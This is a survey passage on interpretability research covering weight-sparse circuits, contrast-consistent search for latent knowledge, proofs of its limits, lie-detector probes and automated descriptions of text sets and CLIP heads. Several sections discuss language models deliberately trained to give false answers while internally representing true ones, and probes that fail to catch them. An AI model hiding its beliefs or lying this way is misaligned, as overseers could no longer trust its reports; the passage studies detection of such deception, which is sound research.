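*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes an attempt by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI to change the network instead of the tool. They point out that a circuit built from learned features may reflect the researchers' choice of abstraction as well as the model's mechanism. They aim to understand a computation completely, down to the individual weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. Barez and colleagues call the pursuit of complete understanding ambitious interpretability, and distinguish it from pragmatic work on particular safety tasks.

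Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code and, at every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. The sparsest models kept only about one weight in 1,000. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept across many units. They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, and used software to find the smallest circuit that could do each task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models, which keep all their weights, with the same overall prediction error. Removing the circuit and leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance.

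One task is to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it leaves no unexplained remainder that would need an error node. An early MLP has one neuron that detects an opening quotation mark and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the output.

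A second circuit determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and uses the result to measure nesting. Because they understood the whole mechanism, Gao and colleagues could predict that it would fail on long lists, where extra tokens dilute the average. They then observed this failure in the full model and in dense models of similar ability.

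The successes are small, though. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models are also extremely inefficient to train and run, and the researchers don't expect them ever to match the most capable systems. A possible workaround is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned translations between the two at every layer, so that people can study the sparse model instead of the dense one, but the results so far are preliminary.

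### A language model describes single weights

Each of these circuits covers one task, and the same weight may do something else in another task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a single description could specify when a weight matters across all kinds of text. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and gave those passages to a language model, which wrote about 100 candidate descriptions. Each description was a short program that outputs yes or no for each token.

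The test of a description $f$ is to remove the weight everywhere except where the program answers yes. With $\mathrm{CE}_0$ for the intact model's prediction error, $\mathrm{CE}_\varnothing$ for the error without the weight and $\mathrm{CE}_f$ for the error when the weight acts only where $f$ says it should,

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_f - \mathrm{CE}_0}{\mathrm{CE}_\varnothing - \mathrm{CE}_0}$$

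A good description must recover at least 75% of the weight's effect, and its opposite must recover no more than 25%. The program must also return yes on at most half of all tokens, since a description that always applies would be useless.

When tested on the text used to write them, 37.3% of the descriptions passed for one of OpenAI's sparse models and 12.0% passed for Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. On ten fresh samples of text, with a stricter statistical test, the rates fell to 15.0% and 0.4%. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models.) Nearly all the apparent successes in Pythia were therefore due to chance in the original sample, which reading the descriptions alone would not have revealed. The check measures a weight's effect in the subject model, so it doesn't depend on the describer's judgement. However, it establishes only when a weight matters, not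 what the weight contributes.

The methods divide the work between people and software in different ways:

| Method | Work done by software | Work left to people | Machine-written descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Tests and removes connections | Choose task, prompts, metric and threshold; interpret the circuit | None |
| Attribution graphs | Learns features; builds and prunes the graph | Label and group features; design interventions | Sometimes a first draft of the labels |
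| Weight-sparse circuits | Trains the model; finds a small circuit for each task | Write tasks; remove leftover nodes; interpret and test the circuit | None |
| Single-weight descriptions | Finds affected text; writes and tests descriptions | Design the test and set the pass mark | All of them |

### The case against reverse engineering

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that the field wrongly assumes neural networks can be explained from their smallest parts upward. Scientists don't explain other complex systems this way; meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following molecules. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind might fill a paragraph. If that explanation were adequate, the model could presumably have been much smaller. Any summary must therefore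 leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

They add that the field's record is poor. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the network. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different dataset. The Chinchilla study took months, by their account, and only partly explained its task.

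Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite Google DeepMind, which announced in March 2025 that it was giving this work lower priority. They say that DeepMind's results with sparse autoencoders had been disappointing, and that the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. They would move resources to representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and uses them to control behaviour. Hendrycks has worked on this method.

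The DeepMind result is evidence against using sparse features as detectors, but attribution graphs use them for a different purpose. Transcoders learn features in a similar way, though, so the result is still a concern. A reader who replied to the article agreed that single features are often useless. In the reader's study of a small Llama model, 13 of 15 features had almost no effect, but three of five groups of features that were active together had effects two to seven times as large as that of the best single feature. This is one informal report, though it is consistent with Anthropic's need to group features by hand.

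The argument from size is a reason to doubt that an entire model can be explained briefly, but it doesn't rule out a short explanation of one behaviour, such as the quotation-mark circuit. The evidence on unusual cases is mixed. The indirect-object circuit missed most of GPT-2 small's errors, as Hendrycks and Hiscott would predict, but the bracket circuit led researchers directly to an error.

Two months before the article appeared, Lindsey and colleagues had argued for working from the bottom up. A simple probe might confirm that a model plans its rhymes, but only after someone suspects that it does. The researchers had expected the model to improvise and changed their minds because of the graph. They concede that they neither registered their predictions in advance nor ran a blind comparison, and they regard top-down methods as complementary.

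The critics are right about the current tools when it comes to safety work. Lindsey and colleagues write that finding nothing wrong with a model using their method would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe, because the method could easily have missed a problem.

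## Contrast-consistent search for what a model knows

A circuit shows how a model produces an output, but usually not whether the model's activations contain more accurate information than the output. Burns and colleagues had two reasons to expect that they sometimes do. A model trained to imitate text may repeat common misconceptions, and a model trained on human ratings can learn to make errors that the raters don't notice. In both cases, the activations might still distinguish true statements from false ones.

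An ordinary probe needs a list of correct answers to find that separation. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is meant for questions where nobody has such a list, so it relies on the logic of negation instead.

### How the method works

1. Write each yes-no question twice, once with each answer. "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a contrast pair, $x^+$ and $x^-$. One of the two is true.
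2. Run the model on both texts and record the activations at the last token, $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$.
3. Normalise the activations. The most obvious difference within a pair is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", which has nothing to do with truth. To remove it, subtract the average "Yes" activation $\mu^+$ from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No":

$$\tilde\phi(x^+) = \phi(x^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x^-) = \phi(x^-) - \mu^-$$

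4. Train a linear probe $p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \tilde\phi(x) + b)$ on the result. The vector $\theta$ is a direction in activation space, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that $p(x)$ can serve as the probability that the text is true.

Training minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = [p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min(p(x^+),\, p(x^-))^2$$

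Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to the "No" version. The two values should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.1, so the consistency loss is $(0.9 - 0.8)^2 = 0.01$. The confidence loss is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, and the total is 0.05. The probe's answer to the question is the average of 0.9 and $1 - 0.2$, or 0.85, which counts as "Yes".

Each loss penalizes a trivial way to minimize the other. A probe that always output 0.5 would have no consistency loss but a confidence loss of 0.25, while always outputting 0 would eliminate the confidence loss but maximize the consistency loss.

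However, neither formula depends on which answer is true. A probe would have zero loss if it gave 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text whenever the question had an even number of words, and did the reverse whenever the number was odd. A probe could do equally well with any other yes-no property of the questions, provided the activations contain it in a form that flips within each pair.

The losses also don't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood. Burns and colleagues tried both readings on each test set and kept the more accurate one, so no probe could score below 50%. They describe how this choice could in principle be made without the correct answers, but their reported results use the answers to make it.

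### Accuracy on ten datasets

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, with tasks that included judging whether a film review is positive, sorting texts by topic and choosing the more sensible ending to a story. They turned every task into a choice between two answers, sampled 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest) and used about nine prompt wordings per dataset. They trained the probe on 60% of the examples and tested it on the rest.

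They compared CCS with the model's own "zero-shot" answer, the option it gives the higher probability when the prompt contains no solved examples. Because models often favour one option, they calibrated these answers so that each option was chosen half the time. Logistic regression, an ordinary probe trained on the correct answers, served as a ceiling. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its fourth column shows results for a simpler label-free method described below.

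| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Top principal component | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 65.3 | 90.5 |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |

The averages leave out T0 because it had trained on nine of the ten datasets. On the other five models, CCS beat the zero-shot answers by an average of 4 points, or just under 2 points without T5. On GPT-J, the only one of the six models built like GPT-2 and today's chat models, CCS reached 61.7% on questions where guessing gives 50%. But its accuracy varied only about half as much as that of the zero-shot answers when the researchers reworded the prompts.

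The direction also carried over between tasks. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained on each dataset separately. So CCS had found something more general than a quirk of one dataset's wording.

The test most relevant to detecting falsehoods used misleading prompts. The researchers put several wrongly answered questions before the real one, hoping the model would imitate the errors. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy stayed high, at 83.8% compared with 82.1% before.

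A footnote in the paper weakens the apparent implication that UnifiedQA encoded the correct answers even when it output wrong ones. The models behaved much the same when the questions in the prefix had correct answers, so the prefix may have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy only because it was unusual. The result also depended on which activations the probe used. CCS accuracy held up on activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the input, but fell from 81.0% to 73.5% on those from its decoder, which writes the output. That drop was nearly as large as the drop in accuracy of the model's own answers. Burns and colleagues didn't test models that lie deliberately, because they knew of no way to set up such a test at the time.

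### Burns's argument for doing without labels

A gain of 4 points would not have attracted much attention by itself. Burns's larger claim was that label-free methods are more likely to keep working when models know more than people do. Human feedback works today because people can check most of what a model says. Once they can't, a method that depends on their judgements will either be limited to claims they can assess or learn to repeat their mistakes. A method that uses no human judgements need not fail at that point, so its success on questions people can check is at least some evidence that it will work on questions they can't.

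Burns pointed out that the search might find what a person would say is true instead of what the model believes. Representing what a person would say can help a model predict human text, and this property is as consistent under negation as truth is. He guessed that the models of 2022 might represent only what a person would say. For future models, he proposed searching for every direction with a low loss and then choosing among them. He expected only a few "truth-like" features, perhaps two to eight, one of which would be the model's own belief. A question that no human can answer could then tell the candidates apart, because the feature for human opinion should stay near 50% while the model's own belief should be confident.

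Paul Christiano, who with two colleagues had posed the problem of "eliciting latent knowledge" from a model, thought that the emphasis on avoiding labels was misplaced. He argued that a label-free method works only if the model represents truth in a fairly simple way, such as a single direction. But in that case a probe trained with labels should work as well, because answering honestly would be simpler than almost any strategy for fooling the person who supplies the labels. If the model represents truth in a complicated way, neither kind of method is likely to work. Christiano would therefore use whatever labels exist and keep consistency mainly as a check. He also found the results less surprising than Burns did, since activations near the output should contain something close to the answer the model is about to give.

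Burns and Christiano held similar views on the main hypothesis, that future models will represent truth simply or will do so after an easy modification. Burns put the probability at 75 to 80%, and Christiano thought it more likely than not.

Burns expected a handful of truth-like features, but one commenter objected with a hypothetical model that stores each fact along its own axis, with the fact on one side of zero and its negation on the other. Any direction that combines all the axes, each with a weight of +1 or −1, gives every fact and its negation opposite values. For 100 facts there are $2^{100}$ such directions, one for each choice of signs, and all are perfectly consistent, but only one represents truth. The commenter doubted that real models store facts this way, but expected them to group facts by who believes them, which would also increase the number of candidate directions.

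### A proof that consistency doesn't identify knowledge

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google initially hoped to use CCS to detect deception, but in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) they proved that the CCS loss does not restrict which property of the questions a probe finds.

Their first theorem generalises the example about even and odd numbers of words. Sort the questions into two groups in any way at all, and let $h(q)$ be 1 for questions in one group and 0 for the others. Now define a probe by $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$. Substituting these into the losses gives

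$$[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 = 0, \qquad \min(h,\, 1-h)^2 = 0$$

The second expression is zero because one of $h$ and $1-h$ is always zero. The probe has the lowest possible loss, and its answers reproduce the arbitrary grouping.

A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers the values in between. It starts from any trained probe and any grouping of the questions. Wherever the two disagree, the researchers replace each of the probe's two numbers with 1 minus that number. In the cat example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The sum misses 1 by 0.1 in both cases, so the consistency loss is unchanged, but the answer flips from "Yes" to "No". To keep the confidence loss the same too, the researchers had to correct the original formula, which rewards values near 0 but not values near 1. With the corrected formula, the total loss is 0.02 before and after.

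These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A linear probe can express only some groupings, and the activations may make truth easier to find than most alternatives. The proofs do rule out the original reason for expecting CCS to work. If CCS does find truth, the cause must lie in the model, the prompt or the training procedure, because the loss would be just as low for some other feature.

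### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS finds in practice by adding distractions to the prompts. They used Chinchilla and two versions of T5, and trained each probe from 50 random starting points. In the simplest experiment, the task was to judge film reviews, and every prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. On Chinchilla, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Many of the CCS probes had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed", some with 100% accuracy.

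This is puzzling at first, because both texts in a pair end in the same random word, so the word doesn't change within the pair. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. Models seem to represent combinations of properties along separate directions. One direction might be active for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and inactive for the other two combinations. It is then active for exactly one text in every pair, and the random word alone determines which one. Normalisation removes the average difference between "positive" and "negative" but leaves this direction in place.

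Real prompts don't end this way, so the next experiment used a more natural distraction. Each prompt described a character called Alice as an expert on film reviews and gave her opinion of the review, again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion, and their output depended little on the review. For the version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the researchers had to state her opinion five times to get a clear effect. They also admit that the probes may not represent an opinion at all, because a direction that encodes whether Alice's word matches the final word of the prompt would produce the same result.

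In a third experiment, the task was to identify a text's topic. The solved examples in the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers whenever the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism, but the prompt never stated her view of the new text. When the new text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave the answer Alice would give, though they performed well on other topics. The simpler label-free methods mostly gave the right answer, and the instruction-trained T5 was unaffected.

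Even ordinary changes to the prompt's wording affected the results. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the probes for Chinchilla did poorly with a plain prompt and better with one that asked for literal, carefully researched answers. The differences were less systematic on the other models. Such instructions shouldn't matter if the method is reading the model's knowledge. A researcher without labels also would not know which prompt to trust.

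Farquhar and colleagues expect methods that come after CCS to have this problem too. Representing the beliefs of political groups, famous people and fictional characters would probably help a model predict internet text, and each of those sets of beliefs can be as coherent as the model's own. Adding more rules of logic would eliminate the banana probe but not probes that track these other beliefs. This part of the argument has less evidence behind it than the rest. When the researchers looked for cases in which CCS picked up the mistaken beliefs that go with a political stance, they got only inconsistent probes with low accuracy.

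### What accounts for the accuracy

Scott Emmons, another AI researcher, suggested that CCS beats guessing because of its contrast pairs rather than its consistency loss. The original paper had included a simpler method that subtracts one activation in each pair from the other and finds the direction along which these differences vary most, the top principal component. This method doesn't use consistency at all, yet it averaged 70.1% against 71.2% for CCS. Each pair contains the same question with opposite answers, so subtracting cancels most of what the two texts share, and on simple tasks the largest remaining difference often tracks the truth. Farquhar and colleagues likewise found that standard clustering on Chinchilla did about as well as CCS and varied less between runs.

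Fabien Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023) tested CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. Some results favoured CCS. A single probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well as a separate probe for each, which supports the idea that the datasets share a direction.

Untrained probes with random parameters were also surprisingly accurate, partly because the scoring always picks the better of two readings. Trained probes beat them, but by a smaller margin than they beat 50%. On new questions, some trained probes had a loss above 0.2, which is the loss of a probe that gives 0.4 to every text: $(0.4 - 0.6)^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.2$. Those probes were therefore not consistent and confident in the way the theory requires, even when their answers were right.

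Roger then trained a second probe whose direction had to be at right angles to the first, a third at right angles to both, and so on. On UnifiedQA, accuracy fell from 92% to 91% after the first step and declined only slightly over 20 probes. Roger took this as evidence that CCS finds one of many candidate directions. When Roger removed the direction that joins the average true activation to the average false one, all the probes fell to chance, including those trained with labels. The 20 directions may therefore be partial readings of one property spread across many dimensions, rather than 20 rival versions of the truth.

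Levinstein and Herrmann, whom Farquhar and colleagues cite, found that CCS sometimes learns features uncorrelated with truth. They drew a similar philosophical conclusion, that consistency alone can't guarantee that a method has identified truth.

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, reviewed this record a little over a year after the original paper. He credited Burns with trying a simple idea that many people, Chan included, had expected to fail, and he thought some truth-like feature is prominent on many simple datasets. But he judged that CCS in its original form was not a promising way to find out what a model knows. He also objected to calling it label-free, since the correct answers are used to decide which end of the probe's scale means "true". He said fairer comparisons lowered the headline numbers, though he believed the basic results still held.

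### Repairs

Laurito and colleagues try to remove the distractions before training the probe. They first average the two activations in each contrast pair. The average should contain no information about which text is true, since each pair has one true and one false member, but it does contain whatever the two texts share, such as the word "Banana". A clustering algorithm groups the pairs by these averages, and the researchers normalise each group separately. The random word is constant within the "Banana" group, so normalising removes the combined direction along with the difference between "positive" and "negative".

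On the open model Mistral-7B, this cluster normalisation raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% on the random-word prompts and from 56% to 77% on the prompts with Alice's opinion. The accuracy of the simpler method based on the top principal component rose from 51% to 81% on random words but hardly changed on Alice's opinion. Probes trained with labels reached 94% on random words and 85% on Alice's opinion, so normalisation recovers much but not all of the lost accuracy.

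Cluster normalisation did not reduce the sensitivity of CCS to wording on a set of claims designed to exploit misconceptions. CCS scored 66% with a plain prompt and 76% when the prompt invoked a careful professor. With cluster normalisation, the scores were 65% and 76%. The professor prompt changes the answers the model represents, so there is no distracting word for normalisation to remove. Laurito and colleagues state that their method can't distinguish a model's own knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

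Their experiments also suggest that the original criticism was somewhat too strong. They could not reproduce the result about Alice and companies on any of the three models they tried, and obtained high accuracy with ordinary CCS. On Mistral-7B, few probes followed Alice's stated opinion, although most still failed to judge the review. On other models, her opinion often distracted the probes, but less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. The two teams used different models, so their results don't contradict each other, but they show that the most prominent feature varies from model to model.

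Burns later co-authored the paper on internal coherence maximization (Wen and colleagues, 2025), which also aims to replace human labels with coherence. The method searches for a set of answers that is coherent according to the model's own predictions, instead of a direction in its activations. This avoids the technical problems of a linear probe but doesn't obviously solve the conceptual problem, because a conspiracy theorist's answers can also be coherent.

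### Tests on models with known hidden answers

Burns and colleagues did not have a model that gave false answers while representing the true ones. Mallen and Belrose (2023) built such models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They trained models on 12 datasets to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. Simple probes could recover the right answer even when Bob's name made the model give the wrong one, including on problems harder than those used to train the probes. Compared with the misleading prompts, this is better evidence that activations can hold an answer the model doesn't give. However, the errors were artificial, and the models had also learned to give the correct answers when Bob's name was absent.

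Two evaluations from 2026 used harder cases and got worse results. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 reasoning models to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say, and confirmed the beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning. Cooney compared four lie detectors, two of them probes on activations. Across 31 ordinary models (2 billion to a trillion parameters) that were prompted to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, both probes became much less accurate. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with 82% accuracy averaged over lies and honest answers. Cooney notes that this result is partly an artefact, because he had selected beliefs that were visible in the reasoning.

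von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, came closest to testing the worry about simulated beliefs. They had three models play characters whose convictions contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses that people then reviewed. The question was whether a probe would flag the character's falsehoods or accept them as true. Many of the eight probes they took from earlier research failed, especially when they had to separate correct from incorrect answers given by the same character. The researchers recommend training data in which truth doesn't coincide with other properties. That advice concerns probes that learn from examples of truth and falsehood, so labels haven't solved the problem either.

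### Which part of the bet fails

The proofs and the distractor experiments refute the claim that set CCS apart from other probes, that consistency under negation is rare enough to identify knowledge. Stricter logical rules would still admit the beliefs of any coherent character. This also weakens Burns's argument about superhuman models. A label-free method can be applied to questions that no person can answer, but researchers could not tell whether the probe had found the model's belief, a human opinion or an accident of the prompt. On ordinary questions, they can catch such mistakes by checking the correct answers. Later activation decoders give up this independence from labels by training on questions with known answers.

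A narrower version of the empirical finding still holds. On simple questions, contrast pairs reveal a direction that often tracks the truth, and a researcher can find it with almost no labels. Activations can also contain a correct answer when the output is wrong, as they do in the models trained to mislead Bob. Christiano asked how simply a model represents truth, particularly truths that people don't know. That question remains open because every experiment so far has used questions whose answers people could check.

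The failure also matters for automated description. Steinhardt's plan for describer models depends on automatic checks that are precise and easy to compute. The CCS loss was such a check, and a probe that detected the word "banana" could pass it. Training a describer against an automatic score could fail in the same way if false descriptions can score as well as true ones.

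## Describing text collections and image-model components in words

A CCS probe outputs a number for each question, but Steinhardt and other Berkeley researchers also built two early systems that output descriptions in words. One describes how two collections of text differ, and the other describes the attention heads of an image model. Both rank candidate phrases by an automatic score, so both face the problem that made CCS fail.

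### Proposing a difference and checking it

*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) uses two language models to describe how two sets of texts differ. The first proposes phrases that might be truer of one set than of the other, and the second checks them on a larger sample. This could show how public opinion on Twitter changed in a year, for which someone might otherwise have to read thousands of posts. The same method can describe a neuron if one set contains texts that activate it and the other contains texts that don't.

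1. Train a small classifier to tell the two sets apart, and use its confidence to find texts typical of each.
2. Show GPT-3 five texts from each set and have it complete a sentence that begins "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". Repeat with different texts to get 60 candidates.
3. Draw 400 random pairs, each with a text $x_1$ from group 1 and a text $x_0$ from group 0. For each candidate $s$, ask UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, whether $s$ is truer of $x_1$ than of $x_0$. Then swap the two texts and ask again.
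4. Rank the candidates by their average score and output the best five.

If $V$ is 1 when UnifiedQA answers yes and 0 when it answers no, the score for one pair is

$$\hat{h}_s(x_1, x_0) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[V(s, x_1, x_0) - V(s, x_0, x_1) + 1]$$

The score is 1 if the model says yes only in the correct order, 0 if it says yes only in the wrong order, and ½ if the order makes no difference. GPT-3 could read only a few texts at a time and sometimes wrote a description that fitted just one of them, an error the second step is meant to catch.

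Neither GPT-3 nor UnifiedQA had learned its task, and no training data existed, so Zhong and colleagues compiled 302 descriptions, such as "loves school" and "is written in first person". GPT-3 wrote texts to match each one, and crowdworkers removed the texts that didn't. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to recover the description from the texts, and UnifiedQA to recognise which texts fitted a description.

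The researchers tested the system on 54 text-classification tasks for which people had already described one of the two classes. They graded the output without knowing which version of the system had produced it. The table shows the number of tasks where at least one of the five descriptions matched or came close to a human one.

| Version | Same meaning | Close | Total, out of 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
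| GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters, no checking | 4 | 0 | 4 (7%) |
| The same, with checking | 11 | 6 | 17 (31%) |
| The same, with a fine-tuned proposer | 22 | 11 | 33 (61%) |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, with checking | 31 | 10 | 41 (76%) |

The last step is early evidence that description improves with model capability, since only the size of the proposer changed. But the thirteenfold increase in size raised the number of successful tasks by 8, while checking raised it by 13 and fine-tuning on a few hundred examples raised it by 16. A version of the fine-tuned model restricted to the 302 training descriptions succeeded on only 10 tasks, so the model was not just repeating its training set. These totals allow five attempts per task. If only the top-ranked description counts, the best system succeeds on 32 tasks, or 59%.

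Agreement with people is an imperfect measure because the people may be wrong. One dataset was supposed to separate subjective from objective sentences, and several research groups had used it that way. The system described the "objective" class as plot summaries of films and the "subjective" class as quotes from film reviews. Both descriptions got the lowest grade. The researchers then reread the paper that introduced the dataset and found that the sentences had come from exactly those sources.

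A description can also lead to an experiment. The system reported that the spam in a set of text messages contained more hyperlinks. Zhong and colleagues then ran ten of their own work messages containing links through a classifier trained on that dataset. It marked all ten as spam, but none of them after they removed the links.

The checker was the weaker half of the system. Even when the researchers gave it the human-written description, it often failed to distinguish the two classes, and it detected hyperlinks less reliably than a simple rule would have. For a set of questions about an entity, the system's best description was "contains a word that rhymes with 'tree'".

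### Adding a goal, and training against the score

Any real difference between two sets can score well, even one that nobody cares about. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore let the user state a goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs. In a sample from their collection of 675 open problems, stating the goal raised the share of relevant proposals from 52% to 79%. They also built 300 artificial problems in which the most obvious difference was irrelevant to the goal. The full system found the intended difference in 12% of these problems with a GPT-3 model as proposer and in 27% with GPT-4, so the more capable describer again did better.

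In a small side experiment, the open model Flan-T5 wrote several descriptions of a small group of texts, scored them itself, and was then trained on the best. The score measures how much more often a description is true of texts in that group than of texts in a comparison group. The average rose from 0.22 to 0.37 by the model's own judgement, but only from 0.07 to 0.10 when crowdworkers judged the same thing. The improvement was real but only about a fifth as large as it was by the model's scores, so any plan to train describers on automatic rewards has to allow for that gap.

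### Splitting up CLIP's image representation

*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) describes parts of a model instead of a set of texts. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, trained on captioned images to place a picture and its caption close together in a shared space. It can classify a photo without further training by finding the label, such as "An image of a dog" or "An image of a cat", whose vector is closest to the photo's.

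The image network they studied is a transformer whose tokens are patches of the picture. An additional token gathers information from the patches, and its final state, after a linear projection, becomes the image's vector. As in any transformer, that state is a sum of what the components have added. With layers $l$, heads $h$ and patches $i$,

$$M_{\text{image}}(I) = \sum_{l,h,i} c_{l,h,i} + \text{contributions from the MLPs and the initial token}$$

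The projection puts every term in the shared space, so each head's contribution can be compared directly with the vector of a phrase.

Most of the terms have little effect on accuracy. In the middle-sized of three CLIP models, replacing all the direct MLP contributions with their averages lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photos, from 75.25% to 74.12%. The direct contributions of the early attention layers also mattered little. Nearly all the direct effect came from the last four attention layers, which have 64 heads in total.

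An algorithm called TextSpan then picks phrases for each head from a pool of 3,498:

1. Record the head's contribution to each of a large number of images.
2. For every phrase in the pool, take the dot product of its vector with each of these contributions. Choose the phrase for which the result varies most from image to image.
3. Subtract the chosen phrase's direction from the head's contributions and from the other phrases' vectors.
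4. Repeat until the head has enough phrases, at most 60 in these experiments.

The algorithm is greedy, meaning it picks the best phrase at each step and never revises earlier choices. The subtraction keeps it from picking five near-synonyms in a row.

Some heads were specialists. The top phrases for one were "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", while another had five phrases about single letters of the alphabet. Others specialised in colours, textures, places or the number of objects. Later researchers have also reported letter-reading heads in late layers, according to *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026). But the phrases for many heads have no obvious theme. One head got "A bowl", "A bottle", "Nostalgic pathways", "A laptop" and "Reflective ocean view".

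To test the phrases together, Gandelsman and colleagues kept only the part of each head's output that lay along the directions of its 60 phrases, and replaced everything outside the last four attention layers with averages. Accuracy was still 72.77%, which shows that these directions hold most of what CLIP needs for classification. The result is weaker evidence that the phrases describe the directions correctly, because changing the wording while keeping the vectors would not affect accuracy. The image patches provide a separate check on the wording. When a head that specialises in places responded along "Photo taken in Paris, France", most of the contribution came from the patches showing the Eiffel Tower.

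The choice of phrases can also depend on the algorithm. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) compares TextSpan with another way of selecting five phrases per head. For some heads the two lists were nearly the same, but for others they shared only a broad theme.

### Removing the heads that respond to place

The most practical test used Waterbirds, a dataset that combines photos of birds with backgrounds of land or water. CLIP relies on the background, so it often mistakes a land bird for a water bird when there is water behind it. Gandelsman and colleagues read the phrases for each head, labelled its role by hand, and replaced the direct contributions of all the heads for places and locations with their averages. For comparison, they did the same to ten random heads and reported the best of five attempts. The table gives CLIP's percentage accuracy on whichever combination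 of bird and background it classified worst.

| Heads removed | ViT-B-16 (smallest) | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 47.7 | 37.2 |
| Ten random heads | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |
| Location heads | 57.5 | 72.9 | 43.3 |

The gain of 25 points in the middle-sized model is impressive for a change that needed no training, but it was the largest of three, and removing random heads gave a gain of 10 points. CLIP also became slightly worse at recognising water birds on water, where the background had been helping. In the largest model, accuracy on these images fell from 69.8% to 62.3%. Still, removing the heads with location phrases worked better than removing random heads in every model, so the phrases contained information about what the heads do.

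### Neurons that act through later heads

TextSpan can't say much about CLIP's neurons, because the MLPs have so little direct effect on the output. Removing neurons and watching the result doesn't work well either, since later components compensate, as they do in GPT-2 small. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, instead calculate what a neuron $n$ contributes by way of the attention heads in later layers:

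$$\phi_n(I) = \sum_{l',h,i} \big(p_i\, a_i^{l',h}\big)\,\big(P\, W_{VO}^{l',h}\, w_n\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the neuron's activation at patch $i$, and $a_i^{l',h}$ is a later head's weight on that patch. The second bracket is the neuron's write direction $w_n$ after it passes through the head's matrix and the final projection. Only the first bracket depends on the image.

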